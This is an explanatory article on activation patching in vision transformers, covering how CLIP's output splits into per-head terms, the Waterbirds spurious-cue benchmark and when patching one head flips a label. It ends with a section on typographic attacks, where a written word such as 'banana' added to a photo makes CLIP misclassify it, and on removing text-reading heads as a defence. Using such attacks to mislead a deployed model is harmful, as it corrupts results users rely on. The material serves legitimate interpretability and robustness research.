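# Changing a vision model's classification by patching a spurious-cue head, and what the change shows

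## Attention heads, spurious cues and activation patching

Activation patching tests what one part of a neural network contributes to the network's output. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces that part's output with the output it had on a different input, and sees how the prediction changes. For example, suppose a network that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds labels a photograph of a mallard in a forest as a landbird. The researcher runs the same photograph again, but replaces the output of one attention head (one of a few hundred small units that move information within the network) with the output that head had on a picture of a lake, and the label changes to waterbird.

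The mallard example is hypothetical, but people seriously argue this way. They reason that the head responded to the forest and the forest produced the wrong label, so the network was classifying the background rather than the bird. How much of this follows depends on what a head's output is and where it goes.

### How a vision transformer gets from an image to a label

The vision transformer applies an architecture built for text to images. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut an image into square patches and treat each patch the way a language model treats a word. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224 by 224 pixel image becomes a sequence of 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The sequence also includes a class token, a vector that corresponds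 to no part of the image and starts out the same for every image. Its final state represents the whole image, and the label depends on that state alone.

The sequence then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, followed by a small feed-forward network (an MLP), which works on each position separately. The attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights over all positions in the sequence, which sum to one. It applies its own linear map to the vectors at those positions and takes their weighted average. If a head gives most of the class token's weight to patches of tree trunk, what it adds to the class token depends mostly on those patches. The "Base" model that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in total, and "Large" has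 24 layers of 16, or 384.

What matters most for patching is that each block adds its result to the vector already there and overwrites nothing. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, unroll it into a plain sum. Leaving aside a normalisation step, which rescales the vectors and which they treat separately, the final class token is

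$$z_{\text{final}} = z_{\text{start}} + \sum_{l}\sum_{h} a_{l,h} + \sum_{l} m_{l}$$

where $a_{l,h}$ is the vector that head $h$ in layer $l$ adds to the class token and $m_l$ is the vector that the MLP in layer $l$ adds. To patch a head is, in the simplest case, to swap one of the $a_{l,h}$ for another vector.

The terms are not independent, though, because later layers take the running total as their input. A new vector in layer 10 changes what the heads in layers 11 and 12 compute. A head's direct effect is what its output adds straight to the final representation, with the later layers' outputs held fixed. Its total effect is the whole change in the model's output, including changes that arise when later layers recompute from the altered total. Researchers can measure either effect, and the two may differ.

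An ordinary classifier finishes with a trained layer that maps the final class token to scores for a fixed list of classes. Much of the work on spurious cues uses CLIP instead, a model that Radford and colleagues introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and training pushes the vector for an image close to the vector for its own caption and away from the captions of other images. This gives a classifier for free. To sort birds, one writes a short text for each class ("An image of a waterbird", "An image of a landbird"), encodes both, and picks the text whose vector lies closest to that of the image:

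$$\text{sim}(I,t)=\frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\,M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert\,\lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert}$$

The procedure is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the classes. In effect, the text encoder produces the weights of a linear classifier.

CLIP's image vector is a linear projection of the final class token (again up to normalisation), so the inner product in the numerator splits up in the same way as the sum above, with one term for each head. If a head's term for the waterbird text is larger than its term for the landbird text, the head pushes the classification towards "waterbird", and the difference between the terms measures how much. The length of the image vector in the denominator is the same for both texts, so it doesn't affect which one scores higher.

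### Spurious cues and the Waterbirds dataset

A core feature is an image property that defines the class, such as the shape of a mallard's bill and body. A spurious cue is a property that correlates with the class in some collection of images without defining it, as water does with ducks. Whether a property is spurious depends on the task. Water would be the core feature in a task that sorts photographs into lakes and forests.

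Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds in which the experimenter controls the cue. They cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection and pasted each one onto a water background (ocean or natural lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds (such as gulls, puffins and pelicans) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds, so there are four groups of bird and background. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, which leaves only 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 images. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) gives the sizes of those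 sets as 1,199 and 5,794 images.

A model that used only the background would classify about 95% of the training images correctly, so average accuracy is a poor way to detect reliance on the background. The usual measure is therefore worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four groups the model handles worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network rather than a transformer, in the ordinary way and measured an average test accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. When they stopped training after one pass through the data, the average was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was only 6.7%. The averages are high partly because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up just over 1% of that set, so a model could misclassify all of them and still average close to 99%.

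Some of the benchmark's original labels are wrong, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes results on a version with corrected labels. The same paper changes the mix of species in the minority group, and the worst-group accuracy of most of the older training methods drops noticeably. Worst-group accuracy therefore depends on which birds are in the minority group as well as on the backgrounds.

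Researchers can test CLIP on Waterbirds without training it on that dataset. The 95% split then has no influence on the model, and any link between lakes and waterbirds comes from the images and captions used in CLIP's pretraining.

Worst-group accuracy measures a model's errors but does not locate the cue inside the network. To locate it, researchers look for spurious-cue heads, which are heads whose attention or output they have associated with a spurious cue. For example, Gandelsman and colleagues found a head in CLIP whose output best matches descriptions of places, such as "Tranquil boating on a lake". A name like "location head" is a hypothesis about what the head does, and one way to test that hypothesis is to replace the head's output.

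### Three ways to replace a head's output

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) set out the basic procedure for language models in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, and it carries over directly to images. The experimenter runs the model on a donor image and saves the chosen head's output, then runs the model on the image of interest, replacing that head's output with the saved one. The experimenter then compares the resulting scores with those from an unpatched run on the same image. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the patched result typically falls somewhere between the model's outputs for the two inputs. Many patches therefore move the scores without changing the label.

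The choice of donor input determines what a patching experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". Patching in activations from the same phrase in Italian finds the parts of the model that process the prompt's language, while activations from "The Louvre is in" find the parts that process the landmark. For the mallard, a donor image of the same bird against a lake changes only the background. An unrelated lake picture with a heron in it changes both the bird and the background, so a head that responds to herons would look like one that responds to water.

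Ablation replaces a head's output without using a donor. Mean-ablation substitutes the head's average output over a dataset, and zero-ablation substitutes a vector of zeros. Heimersheim and Nanda call the mean "slightly more principled", since zero has no special meaning for an activation. A head may add nearly the same vector for every image, with small variations that depend on the content, and during training the later layers always received that constant part. Mean-ablation removes only the variation, while zero-ablation also removes the constant part and can push the network into a state that no real image produces.

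For the mallard, a donor patch would replace the head's response to the forest with its response to a lake, while mean-ablation would replace it with the head's average output. If mean-ablation changes the label to waterbird, the rest of the network must already have favored that label, whereas a change after a donor patch may be due to the lake response itself.

Published experiments also differ in how much of the model the replacement affects. When Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablate a head, they replace only its direct contribution to the final sum and do not recompute the later layers. They also ablate a set of location heads together and report how this affects Waterbirds accuracy.

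An accuracy figure of that kind differs from the mallard result. A flip is a change in the predicted label of one image after an intervention, towards the right class or away from it. A change in accuracy is the net result of many flips. If accuracy on 100 images of waterbirds on land rises from 50% to 70%, the intervention may have corrected 20 images and spoiled none, or corrected 35 and spoiled 15. The percentage does not identify which images changed, and if the researcher removed a dozen heads at once, it does not show that any one of them would have been enough. A single flip is a definite result for one image, but it does not show whether other images would behave the same way.

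### Where the method comes from

The idea behind activation patching predates transformers. Causal mediation analysis, in the form Judea Pearl gave it in 2001, measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In the standard example, a drug gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches, which is the intermediate variable, also affects the disease. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to language models, treating neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables.

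Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to about 13.1. To measure how much of that change passes through a given component, they kept the sentence about the nurse but set the component to the value it takes in the sentence about the man. This is effectively a donor patch, though they don't call it that. For attention heads, they replaced the attention weights, which set how much the head draws on each token, and left the rest of the head's computation unchanged. In the smallest standard GPT-2, on sentences that test which person a pronoun refers to, intervening on ten heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all 144.

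The term "direct effect" changed meaning when vision researchers adopted it, which can confuse readers of both literatures. Vig and colleagues define the total effect as the effect of editing the input, and the direct effect as the portion that bypasses the component under study. A patch measures what they call the indirect effect. In the work on CLIP, a head's direct effect is the portion of its effect that bypasses the later layers.

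Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, turned the procedure into a three-run method they called causal tracing. A clean run completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". A corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely. The last run keeps the noise but restores one internal state to its clean value, to measure how much of the lost probability returns. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the most effective single state recovered 8.7 of those points. The mallard example works in the opposite direction, with the patch disturbing an intact run. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that restoring a state tests whether it is sufficient for a behaviour, while disturbing it tests whether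 it is necessary.

Researchers now use the noise less often because it does not always damage the answer reliably, but they still use the three runs. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies them to a newer kind of language model and reports recovery on a scale from 0, where the restored state made no difference, to 100, where it brought back the full clean probability. All of these results are measures of probability. An average gain of 8.7 points could come with many changed answers or very few, so the headline numbers from the studies that established the method do not show how many answers changed.

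*Activation Patching in Vision Transformers*, a student blog post, is an early attempt to apply the method to images. It used a twelve-layer vision transformer that often misclassifies photographs once their colour is removed (it classified a grey deer as a cat), and patched activations from the colour version into the run on the grey one. Over 1,000 images, the probability of the correct class changed most when the patch covered the fourth layer or the last layers. Each patch spanned three neighbouring layers because single layers had no distinctive effect, so the experiment gives little evidence about individual heads.

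In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images*, Bahador (2025) states the claim about individual heads most plainly, writing that replacing a head associated with spurious cues "can flip the model's decision, providing insights into ...". The sentence appears in the introduction as an example of what activation patching can do, and the paper does not test it. Bahador's own experiment switches off heads in a network that outputs three measurements of a signal, so there is no class label to flip. The sentence also makes two claims, that such flips happen and that they are informative. If the vector from the lake picture pushes every image towards "waterbird", whatever its background, then patching it in changes the mallard's label without showing why the model first classified the mallard as a landbird.

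## When replacing one head changes the label, and what follows from it

CLIP's score for each class is a sum that includes one term per head, so the gap between two classes' scores also has one term per head. If we count only a head's direct effect, patching it changes only that head's term, and the mallard's label changes when the new term changes the gap's sign.

### The condition for a flip

Scale the vectors of the two class texts to length one and subtract "landbird" from "waterbird":

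$$w=\frac{M_{\text{text}}(t_{\text{water}})}{\lVert M_{\text{text}}(t_{\text{water}})\rVert}-\frac{M_{\text{text}}(t_{\text{land}})}{\lVert M_{\text{text}}(t_{\text{land}})\rVert}$$

The margin $m$ is the inner product of the image vector with $w$, and it has the same sign as the difference between the two similarity scores. A positive margin means that CLIP labels the image a waterbird, a negative one that it labels it a landbird. Inserting the sum over heads gives

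$$m(I)=r(I)+\sum_{l,h}s_{l,h}(I),\qquad s_{l,h}(I)=\langle P\,a_{l,h}(I),\,w\rangle$$

where $P$ is the matrix that projects the class token into the space CLIP shares between images and texts, and $r(I)$ collects the terms for the starting vector and the MLPs. Each head's output reduces to one score, $s$. If the experimenter swaps that output for a vector whose score is $s'$, the margin becomes $m+(s'-s)$. For an image that CLIP labels a landbird, so that $m$ is negative, the label changes exactly when

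$$s'-s>-m$$

Whether the label changes depends on the head's score on this image, the replacement's score, and the initial margin. The condition does not include what the head responds to. In the ViT-L version of CLIP, each head's projected output is a vector of 768 numbers, and the condition uses only one weighted sum of them. A head could encode the forest in detail and still have a score near zero for this pair of classes.

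With more than two classes, each pair of classes has its own $w$, and the label changes when any other class's score exceeds that of the current top class. The new label may not be the one the experimenter intended.

### Three birds in a forest

In this invented example, a background head contributes −1.1 to the margin on each of three forest photographs and averages −0.1 over a dataset with both backgrounds. Replacing its output with that average raises all three margins by 1.0. The contributions of the heads that respond to the bird and of the rest of the model vary between photographs.

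| Photograph | Bird | Background head | Everything else | Margin before | Margin after | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallard in forest | +0.8 | −1.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.8 | changes to waterbird (correct) |
| Gull in forest | +0.3 | −1.1 | −0.5 | −1.3 | −0.3 | stays landbird (wrong) |
| Sparrow in forest | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.5 | −0.9 | +0.1 | changes to waterbird (wrong) |

When people argue from a changed label, they have a case like the mallard in mind. The bird's own contribution was strong but the forest outweighed it, so removing the forest's contribution corrects the label. For the gull, the head has the same score and replacing it moves the margin just as far, but the margin started further from zero, so the label stays the same. An experimenter who recorded only labels would wrongly conclude that the head matters for mallards and not for gulls. For the sparrow, the head had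 been supporting the correct label. Without the forest's contribution, +0.5 from elsewhere (a bluish tint, say) is enough to make the label wrong.

*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) similarly assumes that, for real images, a class score consists of contributions from heads that carry the target class, contributions from heads that carry the spurious attribute, and a small remainder. When the cue suggests the wrong class, the spurious contributions count against the right class, and a correct prediction probably means that the target contributions outweighed them. After the replacement, the mallard becomes such a case, but the gull does not.

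Across a whole dataset, a shift of +1.0 changes every "landbird" label whose margin was between −1.0 and 0 to "waterbird". This corrects the label when the bird is a waterbird and makes it wrong when the bird is a landbird. Mean-ablation replaces the head's score on each image with its average score, so the shifts average out to zero over the dataset that supplied the average. If forest photographs move towards "waterbird", photographs on which the head scored above its average, presumably those with water in them, move towards "landbird".

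### Direct effect and total effect

This calculation ignores layer normalisation and holds the later layers fixed. Many versions of CLIP normalise the final class token before projecting it. They subtract the mean $\mu$ of the token's components, divide by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiply by a learned vector $\gamma$ and add a learned vector $\beta$. To keep the output a sum over heads, Gandelsman and colleagues take $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the ordinary run and treat them as constants. They absorb the multiplier $\gamma/\sigma$ into $P$ and divide the leftover constant equally among the terms.

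A real replacement changes both $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The change in $\mu$ causes no difficulty, because the mean is a sum over components and one can subtract each head's share from that head's output. The standard deviation is not a sum, but it divides everything except $\beta$ by the same positive number, so it can change the sign of the margin only by changing the size of those terms relative to $\beta$'s contribution. Suppose that after a replacement the rescaled part contributes −0.12 and $\beta$ contributes +0.10, so the margin is −0.02 and the label is landbird. If $\sigma$ were a quarter larger, the rescaled part would shrink to −0.096, the margin would be +0.004, and the label would be waterbird. A moderate change in $\sigma$ can change the label only when the margin is already close to zero.

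The later layers can make a much larger difference. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define the effects using the notation $\text{do}(\cdot)$, which means setting a variable by hand. Applied to the margin, and with $a'$ as the replacement, their definitions read

$$\text{total effect}=m(I\mid \text{do}(a_h=a'))-m(I)$$

$$\text{direct effect}=m(I\mid \text{do}(a_h=a',\ \text{all else as in the original run}))-m(I)$$

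As they point out, every change in the output finally arrives through some component's direct contribution. With the normalisation held fixed, the total effect is therefore the head's own change in score plus the changes it causes in the scores of later components:

$$\text{total effect}=(s'_h-s_h)+\sum_{j\ \text{later}}(s'_j-s_j)$$

The flip condition is the same, except that the total effect replaces $s'-s$. If the later components' responses to the patch add −0.9 to the mallard's margin, the total shift is +0.1 instead of +1.0, so the margin ends at −0.1 and the model still classifies the mallard as a landbird. If their responses add +0.4 to the gull's margin, it ends at +0.1 and the gull's label flips after all.

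McGrath and colleagues compared each layer's total effect with its direct effect in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They expected the total effect to be at least as large, since ablating a layer can also disrupt the layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller because later layers partly made up for the loss.

Something similar happens in CLIP. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) replaced the activations of all the MLP neurons in one late layer of a small CLIP model with their averages and let the rest of the network recompute. The model still classified 52.3% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard photograph benchmark. When they instead averaged only the neurons' contributions to the output through later attention heads, accuracy fell to 29.6%. They attribute the difference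 to self-repair.

A head's position affects how much its direct and total effects can differ. The location head whose descriptions include "Tranquil boating on a lake" is in the second-to-last layer of ViT-L, so only one attention block and two MLPs come after it, and its direct effect may well approximate its total effect. That is much less likely for an early head, which can pass information about the background to later heads while adding almost nothing directly to the final sum. McGrath and colleagues saw this pattern in their language model, where ablating early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect.

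A flip in the direct effect is a flip in an edited sum, which the network might never produce when run with the new activation. The direct effect is a good way to account for the margin the network did produce, but a claim about how the model would behave with a different head output requires the total effect.

### Near ties and overdetermined labels

Suppose CLIP labels a puffin a landbird with a margin of −0.05. Zeroing the output of any head that contributes −0.10 raises the margin to +0.05 and changes the label. Many of ViT-L's 384 heads could contribute about that much, including heads for texture, colour or the number of objects. If the experimenter tests only the background head, the label flips and the forest seems to be the explanation. Heimersheim and Nanda warn more generally that many components usually contribute to an output, and that a measure that registers only a change of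 answer can make one component look like the only one that matters because it happened to cross the threshold. An easy safeguard is to remove the other heads one at a time as well and count how many also flip the label.

A head can also contribute to an error even if removing it alone doesn't change the label. Suppose a model labels a grebe in a forest as a landbird. The bird contributes +0.5 to the margin, and two cue heads, one that responds to tree trunks and one that responds to foliage, contribute −0.6 each, for a total of −0.7. Removing either cue head leaves the margin at −0.1, so the label stays landbird, but removing both raises it to +0.5 and changes the label. Someone who tested the heads only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was responsible, although together they are the whole reason for the error.

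Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates it with an example from Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle still breaks when only one rock is removed, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause.

Mueller writes that redundancy is common in networks, but that at the time of writing nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components produce the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. For example, replacing either cue head moves the grebe's margin by +0.6. But the label depends only on the margin's sign, so it can be overdetermined even in a network whose components simply add. Mueller notes a similar loss of information when researchers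 measure continuous effects and then keep only the components above some cutoff.

For direct effects, a single run gives every head's score, and the shift for any set of heads is the sum of the individual shifts. So the smallest set that changes the label consists of the heads with the largest shifts towards the rival class. For total effects, each set needs its own run, and ViT-L has 73,536 pairs of heads and even more sets of three.

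One also cannot reliably predict the effect of changing several components together from the effects of changing each one separately. *Accordion* (2026) tested this in a language model that runs some of its layers a second time. For each of eight sets of three layers, it removed the second pass from each layer separately and then from all three together. The separate effects did not add up to the joint effect, and *Accordion* notes that this mismatch alone does not identify the mechanism.

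Single removals can still be a useful starting point. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) ablated each of the 144 heads of a CLIP model one at a time and measured retrieval performance. Removing one harmful head improved mean recall by up to 1.2%, and removing all the individually harmful heads together improved it further. A similar search would find the grebe's two cue heads only if it measured margins as well as labels.

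### Necessary, sufficient and actual causes

Mueller quotes the philosopher David Lewis's definition of causal dependence, in which one event depends on another if the first would have occurred with the second and would not have occurred without it. A flip satisfies this definition for one image, because the label is landbird with the head's original output but not with the replacement. The original output was therefore necessary for the label, given everything else in that run.

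To test whether the trunk head's output is sufficient for the error, we can patch in the opposite direction, from the forest photograph into a photograph of the same grebe on a lake. If both cue heads score 0 on the lake photograph, the margin there is +0.5. Inserting the trunk head's output from the forest photograph lowers the margin to −0.1 and changes the label to landbird, so that output is sufficient for the error. It is not necessary, because replacing it in the forest photograph with its value from the lake photograph did not change the label. The two heads act like an OR gate, in which either head's output is enough to cause the error.

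Suppose instead that the lake makes each cue head score +0.6, so that the lake photograph has a margin of +1.7. Inserting the trunk head's forest output now lowers the margin to +0.5, and the label stays waterbird. Replacing the trunk head's output in the forest photograph with its lake output raises the margin from −0.7 to +0.5 and flips the label. Each forest output is now necessary for the forest photograph's label and neither is sufficient, as in an AND gate. The forest photograph and the heads' outputs on it are the same in both cases, and only the comparison has changed.

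Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that what a search finds depends on the direction of patching. Putting altered activations into an intact run finds every member of an AND gate but can miss members of an OR gate, and putting intact activations into an altered run does the reverse. Both directions find the members of a third type, the ADDER, whose inputs contribute independently. They sorted connections in the language model GPT-2 small into these three types and checked the result by removing one or two connections from each gate. In the OR gates, removing one changed little. In the AND gates, removing one did about as much damage as removing two, while in the ADDER gates removing two did much more. The ADDER gates also contributed most to the output, which fits Mueller's view that effects in networks mostly add. The grebe's cue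 heads also form an ADDER in their effect on the margin, and they look like an OR or an AND only because the label puts a threshold on the sum.

Lewis held that this kind of dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. On his view, a flip is good evidence that the head's output was a cause of the label, but the absence of a flip doesn't rule this out. McGrath and colleagues point to Joseph Halpern's work on actual causality when discussing how to assign credit to components if later layers compensate. Broadly, people working in this tradition also consider whether the outcome would depend on a factor if other circumstances were held at suitable values. In the grebe example, the label depends on the foliage head once the trunk head is removed, and vice versa. If an account allows such a removal, both heads count as causes of the error.

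The argument about the mallard also assumes that if the forest affected the head and the head affected the label, then the forest produced the label. Mueller uses another of Hall's examples to show why this inference can fail. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker lives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have lived if the boulder had never moved.

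Similarly, the mallard's label can depend on the background head's output, and that output on the forest, without the label depending on the forest. Replacing the forest in the photograph with a lake might raise the background head's term from −1.1 to −0.1. If the other terms fall from +0.1 to −1.0, perhaps because another head responds to the lake as it would to a wet meadow, the margin is −0.3 and the model still labels the mallard a landbird. The label's dependence on the forest would follow if all the information about the background passed through this one head, but Mueller sees no reason to expect single heads to be bottlenecks of this kind. An experimenter can test whether the label depends on the forest by editing the photograph, but not by patching the head.

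### What a flip entails

When a replacement changes the label, the head's original output made the difference on that image, given the replacement used and how the experimenter treated the later layers. The mallard's label changes for any replacement that scores above −0.9. An output from another forest image that scores −0.8 would change it, even though that output still favours landbird.

A head whose replacement flips the label may encode more than the cue. The flip depends on the head's total score, which may have several sources. If −0.8 of the mallard's −1.1 came from the trees and −0.3 from the bird's brown plumage, mean-ablation would remove both parts and the flip would look the same. Such mixtures are plausible in CLIP. Gandelsman and colleagues list the five texts that best describe each head's output, and for one head in the second-to-last layer of ViT-L, the five include "An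 image with dogs", "Joyful toddlers" and "Serene waterfront scene". In their paper on neurons, they found that single neurons often respond to unrelated things, such as ships and cars. *Debiasing CLIP* also reports a separate representation for the association between the class and the spurious attribute, which would not fit neatly on either side of the table above.

A flip also doesn't show that the model relies on the cue in general, since patching results hold only for the inputs tested, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress. If most waterbirds in forests have margins around +2, the model nearly always classifies them correctly despite the background head, and the mallard is an exception. Estimating general reliance requires the distribution of margins over many images, including images chosen without regard to whether they flip.

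A correct new label may also rest on something other than the bird. For example, a heron in a forest might have a margin of −0.6, made up of +0.1 from the bird, −1.1 from the background head and +0.4 from everything else. Mean-ablating the background head raises the margin to +0.4 and correctly changes the label to waterbird. But most of the support for that label comes from the +0.4 contributed by everything else, which could reflect the framing of the picture or a second cue. The sparrow's wrong label has the same source, so the heron's flip looks like a repair and the sparrow's like damage only because the birds' true classes differ.

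Finally, a head may have contributed to the label even if removing it leaves the label unchanged. The gull's background head shifted the margin by a full point, and the grebe's cue heads masked each other's effects. Philosophers call another such case preemption. If Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have, Suzy broke it, even though it would have broken without her. Similarly, a backup head in a network can stay inactive until the active head is removed, then take over, so removing either head alone leaves the label unchanged.

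### Reporting the margin beside the flip

Most of these ambiguities shrink if the experimenter reports the margin before and after the replacement. The mallard's margin moved from −0.2 to +0.8 and the gull's from −1.3 to −0.3, so the head had the same effect on both photographs. Reporting only that the mallard's label flipped and the gull's did not would suggest that the effects differed. The starting margin also reveals near ties, and the shifts identify both of the grebe's cue heads.

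Probability is a poor substitute for the margin, which is the difference between the scores of two answers. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that adds 2 to one answer's score, which can raise that answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. They prefer the score difference because each component adds to it in roughly the same way whatever the others do. They accept accuracy for confirming a finished hypothesis, since whether the model gets the answer right is often what people ultimately care about. A flip is useful for the same purpose, because a margin that moves from −1.3 to −0.3 leaves the label unchanged for someone who has to act on it.

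The margin can also miss causes. If two early heads feed a later component that is already close to its ceiling, replacing either head barely moves the margin, because the other keeps the component there. Even a continuous measure then misses both causes, as Mueller describes for neurons. The margin can also rise for the wrong reason. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch which damages the model indiscriminately tends to even out its answers, which pulls a strongly negative margin up towards zero. They recommend checking the score of each answer separately. For the mallard, that means reporting the similarity to "waterbird" and to "landbird" as well as the difference. If both fall to the level of unrelated texts, the replacement has probably damaged the image representation as a whole, and the new label is weak evidence about the forest.

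## Patching between paired images that differ only in the cue

The change in the mallard's classification is easiest to interpret when the donor image shows the same mallard pasted onto a lake. Any difference between the head's two outputs then comes from the background or from the pasting. Repeating the patch over many birds measures what share of the errors caused by the background one head's output can undo.

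### The procedure

Waterbirds suits this design because anyone with the cut-out birds can paste the same bird onto both backgrounds. Suppose an experimenter has 1,000 waterbirds, each pictured on a lake and in a forest, and first runs the unmodified model on all 2,000 images. The model labels 900 of the birds correctly on the lake but labels 200 of those 900 as landbirds in the forest, and these 200 are the errors caused by the cue. The experimenter excludes the 100 birds that the model mislabels even on the lake, because the patch has no correct label to restore.

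The experimenter then patches one head's lake output into the run on each forest image and lets the later layers recompute. A head writes a vector to each position in the sequence, so the patch can cover all of them or only the class token. If 60 of the 200 labels return to "waterbird", the head undoes 30% of the cue-caused errors. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, a study of language models, call this share the recovery of the patch. For images it is

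$$R_h=\frac{\big|\{i\in E:\ \hat y\big(x'_i\mid \text{do}(a_h=a_h(x_i))\big)=y_i\}\big|}{|E|}$$

where $x_i$ is the bird on the background that suits it, $x'_i$ is the same bird on the other background, $y_i$ is its true class, $\hat y$ is the predicted label, and $E$ is the set of pairs that the model labels correctly on $x_i$ and wrongly on $x'_i$.

Two further runs are worth doing and take little compute. One applies the same patch to the 700 birds that the model classified correctly on both backgrounds, to check whether the model now misclassifies any of them. The other repeats the procedure with landbirds, whose cue-caused errors occur on the lake. A patch that damages the image representation and shifts every prediction towards "waterbird" would correct mallards but not sparrows. If the head carries background information, patching it should correct both, since its output from the forest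 image pushes the sparrow on the lake back towards "landbird".

### Why experimenters patch in both directions

As with the grebe, copying the head's lake output into the forest image tests whether its forest output is necessary for the error, and copying the forest output into the lake image tests whether it is sufficient. For a single pair, the two results together also bound the head's share of the background's effect.

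Let the margin be $b$ on the lake and $-c$ in the forest, with both numbers positive, so that changing the background moves the margin by $b+c$. Let $d$ be the head's own part of that movement, and consider only direct effects. The patch corrects the forest image if $d>c$, and the reverse patch spoils the lake image if $d>b$. If both labels change, adding the two conditions gives

$$d>\frac{b+c}{2}$$

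so the head accounts for more than half of what the background does to the margin. A flip in one direction guarantees much less. With margins of +1.2 on the lake and −0.3 in the forest, a head that contributes 0.5 of the 1.5 between them corrects the forest image (to +0.2) but leaves the lake image at +0.7. Each of the grebe's two cue heads accounted for exactly half of the gap between its photographs, which is why neither could change the label in both directions.

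Recovery depends on the starting margins as well as on the patched head. Near ties between classes raise recovery even for heads unrelated to the cue. A comparison with randomly chosen heads shows how much of the measured recovery to discount.

Measuring the total effect of the reverse patch requires a separate run, because the later layers may respond quite differently to the forest output in the lake run than to the lake output in the forest run.

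### Typographic attacks on CLIP

The vision experiments closest to this design use written words as the cue. In a typographic attack, someone adds a word to a picture, such as "banana" on a photograph of a dog, and the model classifies the picture by the word instead of the object. CLIP is prone to this error. The cue is convenient for patching because every attacked picture has an original that differs only in the added text.

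Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the heads that carry information about the added word into CLIP's class token. They first trained linear probes, simple classifiers fitted to the class token's vector at a given layer, to predict either the object or the word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the layers. Accuracy for the word stayed low through the early layers, climbed steeply in the second half of the network and ended above 99% in every model tested. Most of the increase in accuracy came from the attention blocks, while the MLPs tended to reduce it.

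To find individual heads that attend to text, they put text in the bottom two rows of patches in 10,000 photographs that otherwise contained little writing. For each head, they measured the share of the class token's attention to image patches that fell on those rows. Most heads did not attend disproportionately to them. A few scored more than two standard deviations above the average. These heads were all in the second half of the network, and the word probe became accurate only after the layers that contain them.

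An attention score measures where a head draws its information from but not how that information affects the label, so Hufe and colleagues chose the final set by testing the effect of removing heads. They went down the ranking, removing one head at a time, and kept a head out if its removal raised accuracy on attacked images. They stopped once accuracy on clean images had fallen by one percentage point or ten removals in a row had failed to help. This selected 8 of the 144 heads in the smallest model and between 24 and 29 in the larger ones.

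The table gives accuracy in percent on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The "text blurred" column comes from a separate defence, in which software detects and blurs the text before the picture reaches the intact model.

| CLIP model | Heads removed | Attacked, intact model | Attacked, heads removed | Attacked, text blurred | Clean, intact model | Clean, heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
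| ViT-B | 8 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 79.8 | 79.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| ViT-G | 29 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 83.2 | 82.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 85.1 | 84.7 |

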